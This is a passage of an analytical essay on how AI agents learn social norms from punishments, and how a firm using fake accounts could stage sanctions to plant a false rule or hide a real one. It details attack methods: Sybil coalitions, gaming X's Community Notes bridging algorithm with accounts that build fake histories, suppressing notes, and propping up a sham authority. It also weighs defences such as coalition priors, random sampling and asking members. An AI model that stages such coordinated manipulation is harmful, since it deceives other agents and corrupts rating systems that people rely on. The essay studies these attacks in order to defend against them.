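The researchers tested the model on people in the United States, using stories about imaginary societies. In one story, an authority catches someone "daxing" and takes away all, half or none of that person's "jats". When the story didn't indicate whether the act was wrong but described the authority as just, punishment raised participants' ratings of the act's wrongness by about 1.3 points more than inaction did, on a seven-point scale. The difference was about 0.6 points smaller when the story described the authority as caring little about justice. Participants also learned more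 about the act when the authority punished an ally than when it punished a competitor. Authorities who lost something by punishing looked less selfish.

The firm in the marketplace would do well on all these standards. Its twelve accounts have no visible connection to the sellers they punish, their penalties are mild, and they give up trade when they boycott someone. A learner that reasoned as the participants did would probably conclude that the accounts are fair-minded and that morning listings are wrong. The firm could strengthen the effect by having an account scold a seller it has traded with happily for months.

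In two experiments, *The source of punishment matters* found that punishing unfair sharing changed observers' beliefs about the norm more when an uninvolved third party did it than when the victim did. Earlier studies it discusses found that third-party punishment stops signalling a norm when the punisher profits from it. The defence therefore depends on observers seeing that the punisher profits, which the firm hides by using false identities.

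A learner could instead assume that a harmless act is unlikely to be wrong. Radkani and colleagues ran a version of the daxing story in which the authority punished people harshly on four consecutive days. Participants who were unsure about daxing but trusted the authority ended up agreeing with those who had thought it wrong from the start. Participants who had read that daxing was harmless remained much less convinced that it was wrong, and thought worse of the authority than the others. A newcomer that was sure there was no harm in listing times might likewise come to suspect the firm. But it would also suspect the Awá men who mock a neighbour's bright feathers, and so would miss a real norm.

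The model also leaves out punishers who choose their punishments to make an impression on observers. Radkani and colleagues suggest adding them by placing the model of the observer inside a model of the punisher. This would help a learner catch a careless coalition, but a careful one would choose exactly the punishments a sincere objector would. The learner would then have to look elsewhere for a motive, and could ask who gains if everyone waits until noon. In this market, that includes every seller who competes with the dawn uploader, and most of them have no part in the coalition.

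Current language models may not manage even the simpler reasoning. Wynn and colleagues tested a component that keeps a running estimate of what each established agent believes about the norm and how that agent enforces it. Attention to sanctions seemed to reduce the copying of irrelevant quirks, but did not stop it. The researchers propose that future systems check whether a response would still have drawn a sanction if it had lacked a particular feature. That check would distinguish the noon rule from the firm's other habits, but it would not expose the rule as fake, because the firm really does punish morning listings.

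### Adding the coalition to the list of explanations

The Bayesian learner of Cranefield and colleagues can attribute the nine punishments only to a rule or to a run of unrelated accidents. A designer could add a third explanation, that there is no rule and a coalition is staging the punishments to make it look as if there is one.

Let *L* be the likelihood ratio that the learner would calculate without this possibility. Let *c* be the probability that, if the rule does not exist, a coalition is staging this very rule. Assume the worst case, in which the coalition imitates real enforcement perfectly, so that the record of punishments is just as probable under staging as under a real rule. The new likelihood ratio is then:

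*L* / (1 − *c* + *c* × *L*)

When *L* is small, the coalition hardly matters. As *L* grows, the ratio approaches 1/*c* but never exceeds it. If *c* is 0.01, sanctions can multiply the odds by at most 100, however many there are. If the learner began with odds of 0.001 for the noon rule, those odds can never exceed 0.1.

The table applies this to a learner that expects 30% enforcement and 1% stray punishment, judges by punishments alone and sees thirty morning listings.

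| Morning listings punished | Final odds if the learner ignores coalitions | Final odds with *c* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 0.097 |
| 9 | 13.5 million | 0.1 |

The ceiling exists because a real rule and a perfect imitation produce the same punishments. The learner can use them to rule out accident, but they don't change the relative odds of the other two explanations. This learner initially considered a staged noon rule about ten times as likely as a real one, and it still does after nine punishments or nine thousand.

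The learner would also reject a real arbitrary norm. If the sellers in this market truly objected to morning listings, the learner would see the same nine punishments, reach the same odds of 0.1, and be about 91% confident that its honest neighbours were conspirators. The 50 hidden norms that Li and colleagues devised are all arbitrary, so a learner with these settings could never come to believe in any of them from sanctions alone.

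How much this matters depends on *c*, which is easy to set too high because it applies to one particular rule. Suppose there is a one in a hundred chance that some coalition is operating in the market, and that it could have picked any of a thousand arbitrary rules equally easily. Then *c* for the noon rule is 0.00001, and the odds could rise from 0.001 to 100. A learner using that value would learn real norms quickly but would also accept the firm's fake norm.

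In general, the highest odds the learner can reach equal its starting odds for the rule divided by *c*. This limit is roughly the ratio of real rules of that kind to staged ones. Nobody can measure that ratio, since no one has documented a planted norm in a deployed system. It would also change if learners became more trusting, because planting norms would work more often and presumably more people would try it.

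The designer could at least set *c* separately for each rule. A rule that would shut out one large competitor should get a higher value than a rule about how to greet customers, because somebody has a reason to stage punishments for breaking it. Looking for motives behind each rule is more useful than looking for them in each punisher, although it penalises real norms that happen to be convenient for someone.

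The ceiling applies only to evidence that a coalition can produce. The firm decides when its own twelve accounts list their goods, but not when the other 188 sellers do, so widespread compliance can still raise the odds that the rule is real. So can objections from more people than a coalition could plausibly include. If identity checks convinced the learner that no coalition had more than twelve members, objections from forty separate owners would be evidence of a real rule. A learner that allows for coalitions therefore has to look for facts that would differ between a real rule and a staged one.

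### Agreement between people who usually disagree

A learner might be able to tell staged punishment from sincere punishment by looking at who punishes. Twelve accounts that act alike on everything could easily be run by one firm. A shared norm looks more likely if sellers who disagree about everything else all punish morning listings.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses this idea. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A note appears in public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Researchers call this method bridging. As Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain, the core of the algorithm predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a sum:

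predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint

The algorithm infers the viewpoints from the ratings alone, by fitting all the numbers together so that its predictions come close to those ratings. On X, the inferred viewpoint usually matches political orientation. A note normally needs a helpfulness score above 0.40 to appear.

Suppose raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 all rate a note 1, and raters with a viewpoint of +0.5 all rate it 0. The algorithm in effect draws a straight line through these points and reads off its height in the middle, which is 0.5. Subtracting an overall average of 0.17 leaves a helpfulness of 0.33, so the note stays hidden. The result is the same if ninety raters are on the first side and only ten on the second, because extra raters in the same place do not move the line. If both sides rate the note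 1, its helpfulness is 0.83. (The real algorithm also pulls every number towards zero, which lowers these scores somewhat.)

A norm learner could apply the same test to sanctions. Ninety Sybil identities with the same habits would then count for little more than one. But a rater's viewpoint only summarizes past ratings, and a coalition can choose what ratings its members give. Selvam and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, simulated accounts that first built up contrasting rating histories and then agreed on a chosen note. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-median scores, up to 10.7% could be pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. They estimated the cost at about 30 dollars a note, nearly all of it for phone numbers to verify the accounts.

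These figures are for the core algorithm alone. X also looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. The four-rating minimum adds little protection against accounts that already pose as opponents. The similarity check should work better when the same accounts attack many notes, so a coalition that planted one rule and then stopped would be harder to catch.

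The researchers also designed a safeguard, which X has adopted. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X asked contributors to give, and holds the note back if the result differs too much from the original score. Volunteered ratings don't count toward this second score, and an attacker cannot arrange for its accounts to be asked. If X asked 1% of raters about each note, the attacker would need about a hundred times as many accounts.

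An attacker can also use a bridging system to hide helpful content. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. Some raters marked down helpful notes that leaned in one direction and rated everything else honestly. Once they made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm published none of the notes they targeted, while other notes were unaffected. When raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, as few as 5% could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

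The equivalent attack on a norm learner would make it miss a real norm. Suppose sellers dislike people who repost the same listing every hour, and the firm wants to repost that often. Its accounts could praise hourly reposters, so that sellers appear divided and the learner infers that there is no rule. With 6% of the accounts, the firm would succeed only under the most favorable conditions.

Even when all raters were honest, requiring broad agreement kept roughly 40% or more of the helpful notes from appearing in Truong and colleagues' simulations. In a smaller test where every rater judged every note, the figure was only 1.3%, so sparse ratings probably cause much of the problem. Sanctions are even sparser. X had nearly 127 million ratings, while the newcomer in the marketplace saw nine punishments in a week, far too few to show who usually disagrees with whom.

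Sanctions also show only disapproval. A rater on X can mark a note as helpful or unhelpful, but nobody rewards a seller for listing in the afternoon. And a norm can be real without applying to the whole market. If only the camera sellers object to morning listings, a newcomer that sells cameras needs to know the rule, yet a test of agreement across the whole market would reject it.

Designers also cannot look up how much protection bridging provides. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), nobody has formally characterised what it guarantees, so researchers have to discover its properties by experiment.

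### Finding out which authority counts

Many groups have an authority, such as a moderator, a committee or a chief, that can say what the rules are. A newcomer could consult that authority instead of guessing the rules from punishments, but would first have to find out whom the group listens to.

Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Modules*, gave this problem to agents running on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. A newcomer arrives in a farming village called Skymeadow. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announce which fruit to harvest. The established villagers follow a script and criticise anyone who picks the wrong fruit.

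Before acting, the newcomer predicts whether the villagers would criticise the action and whether each chieftain would. It gives more weight to chieftains whose judgements match the villagers', using a standard method called the Weighted Majority Algorithm. In a simple version, every adviser starts with a weight of 1, which is halved after each mistake, so a chieftain who was wrong five times would have a weight of about 0.03.

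In the first experiment, a single chieftain told everyone to pick apples, but the villagers picked something else and criticised people who obeyed. With only one villager, the newcomer wrongly followed the chieftain. With five villagers, the newcomer almost completely stopped picking apples, while an agent without the extra component kept picking many. In the second experiment, the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains, and the newcomer chose that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time. Each trial ran only three times, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between the two kinds of agent was large.

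This method offers some protection against a false authority. Suppose the firm sets up an official-looking "Sellers' Standards Board" that announces the noon rule. If honest sellers ignore the board and nobody criticises early listings, the board's judgements will keep differing from those of people in the market, and the newcomer will learn to disregard it.

The newcomer judges an authority by whether other participants criticize those who disobey it, and the firm can supply that criticism too. If the firm's accounts scold everyone who disobeys the board, the board will appear to have the market's support. This would be worse than a single planted rule, because the board could then announce a minimum price, or a boycott of the dawn uploader, and the newcomer would accept it as a real norm without seeing any new punishments.

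The firm could also turn the newcomer against a real authority. This might not take much, since criticism from five villagers in the first experiment was enough to make the agent abandon the village's only chieftain. The agent was right to do so in that story, but it would have seen the same thing if the five had been conspirators and the rest of the village, out of sight, had still been loyal to the chieftain. Sarkar and colleagues warn that agents might manipulate such a system for antisocial ends.

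The newcomer's owner can avoid this by naming an authority in advance, such as the marketplace's operator, so that scolding can't change whom the newcomer consults. The operator could then answer that the market has no rule about listing times. That would settle whether the rule is official, but not whether sellers care about listing times, because an operator may not know its members' unwritten customs.

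### Asking the members

To learn about an unwritten custom, the newcomer can question a random sample of sellers, as X does with its raters. The firm would supply only about 6% of the answers, so the answers can raise the odds above the ceiling.

Suppose 80% of sellers would say they object to morning listings if the noon rule were real, but only the firm's accounts would say so if it were staged. Each "yes" multiplies the odds of a real rule over a staged one by about 13, and each "no" divides them by nearly 5. A learner whose odds stay at 0.1 however many punishments it sees could ask ten sellers. Five objections would raise the odds to about 18, while four would raise them only to about 0.3. The chance that five of the ten sellers would be the firm's accounts is less than one in ten thousand.

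The newcomer could also ask the punishers for their reasons. If an account replied that early listings slow down the search page, the newcomer could check that claim. A coalition would do better to answer that this is just how things are done here, but an honest member enforcing an arbitrary norm would often say the same.

Sellers will tire of newcomers who ask about everything. Sellers may also punish a practice they privately don't mind, so a newcomer would be safer asking both what a seller thinks of early listings and what would happen to somebody who posted one. If the answers differ, the rule may be in force even though few people believe in it.

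### Obeying, waiting and enforcing

A newcomer often has to act before it knows whether a punishment is sincere. It can then obey a fake rule or break a real one, and one mistake may be much worse than the other.

The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* subtract an expected cost from the value of any action that might break a rule. The expected cost is the cost of a violation multiplied by the probability that the rule exists. Suppose waiting until noon loses the newcomer 2 dollars of sales a week, and breaking a real noon rule would cost it 20 dollars a week in lost reputation. It should wait if it thinks the rule is more than 10% likely to be real. At odds of 0.1, a probability of about 9%, it would just barely favor listing in the morning. If obeying a rule cost 30 dollars a week, as a minimum price might, the newcomer would never obey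 merely to avoid the 20-dollar penalty.

An attacker can therefore easily get a learner to follow a rule that costs little to obey, even if the learner doubts that the rule is real. The firm can add to the incentive to obey, because its bad ratings hurt the newcomer whether or not the rule is real. If the twelve accounts alone could cost the newcomer 5 dollars a week, and it put the chance that the rule is real at 9%, the expected cost of listing early would be about 6.40 dollars, and waiting until noon would be sensible. The newcomer would then be obeying because of the pressure, without having been convinced by it. It should obey for now, tell its owner and the operator what is happening, and leave its estimate of whether the rule is real unchanged.

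When obeying would do serious damage or be hard to undo, as with cutting off a supplier, the newcomer can wait. Waiting helps only if it brings in the right kind of evidence. In the earlier example, five punishments already took the odds almost to their ceiling, so another month of punishments would add almost nothing. The matter could be settled if the newcomer used that month to question a random sample of sellers, or if the operator investigated the complaining accounts. If the rule is real, however, the newcomer breaks it in the meantime.

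The Bayesian agents can act under uncertainty in two ways. An agent can obey every rule whose probability exceeds a threshold, which may suit cases where violations have serious consequences. Or it can draw a set of rules at random according to their probabilities, follow them for a while and then draw again. A newcomer that redrew every week would obey a rule with a 9% probability in about one week out of eleven. Redrawing encourages exploration, but the newcomer learns little from it when facing a coalition, because the firm will punish it for breaking the rule in the other ten weeks.

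A designer can also set a much higher standard for enforcing a rule than for obeying it. A newcomer that waits until noon to list without good reason loses a few sales, but if it also leaves bad ratings for people who list at nine, it harms honest sellers and helps teach the rule to the next newcomer. The berry-planting agents earned a bonus for punishing anything they thought at least 50% likely to draw the group's disapproval. A learner that had to be 95% sure before punishing anyone would need odds of 19 to one. If it allowed for coalitions, it might never reach those odds from sanctions alone, and the firm would have to keep doing all the punishing itself.

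The same caution would weaken real norms. Newcomers would follow an old custom but leave its enforcement to others. If most sellers were agents of this kind, the custom could die out as the people who had enforced it left the market.
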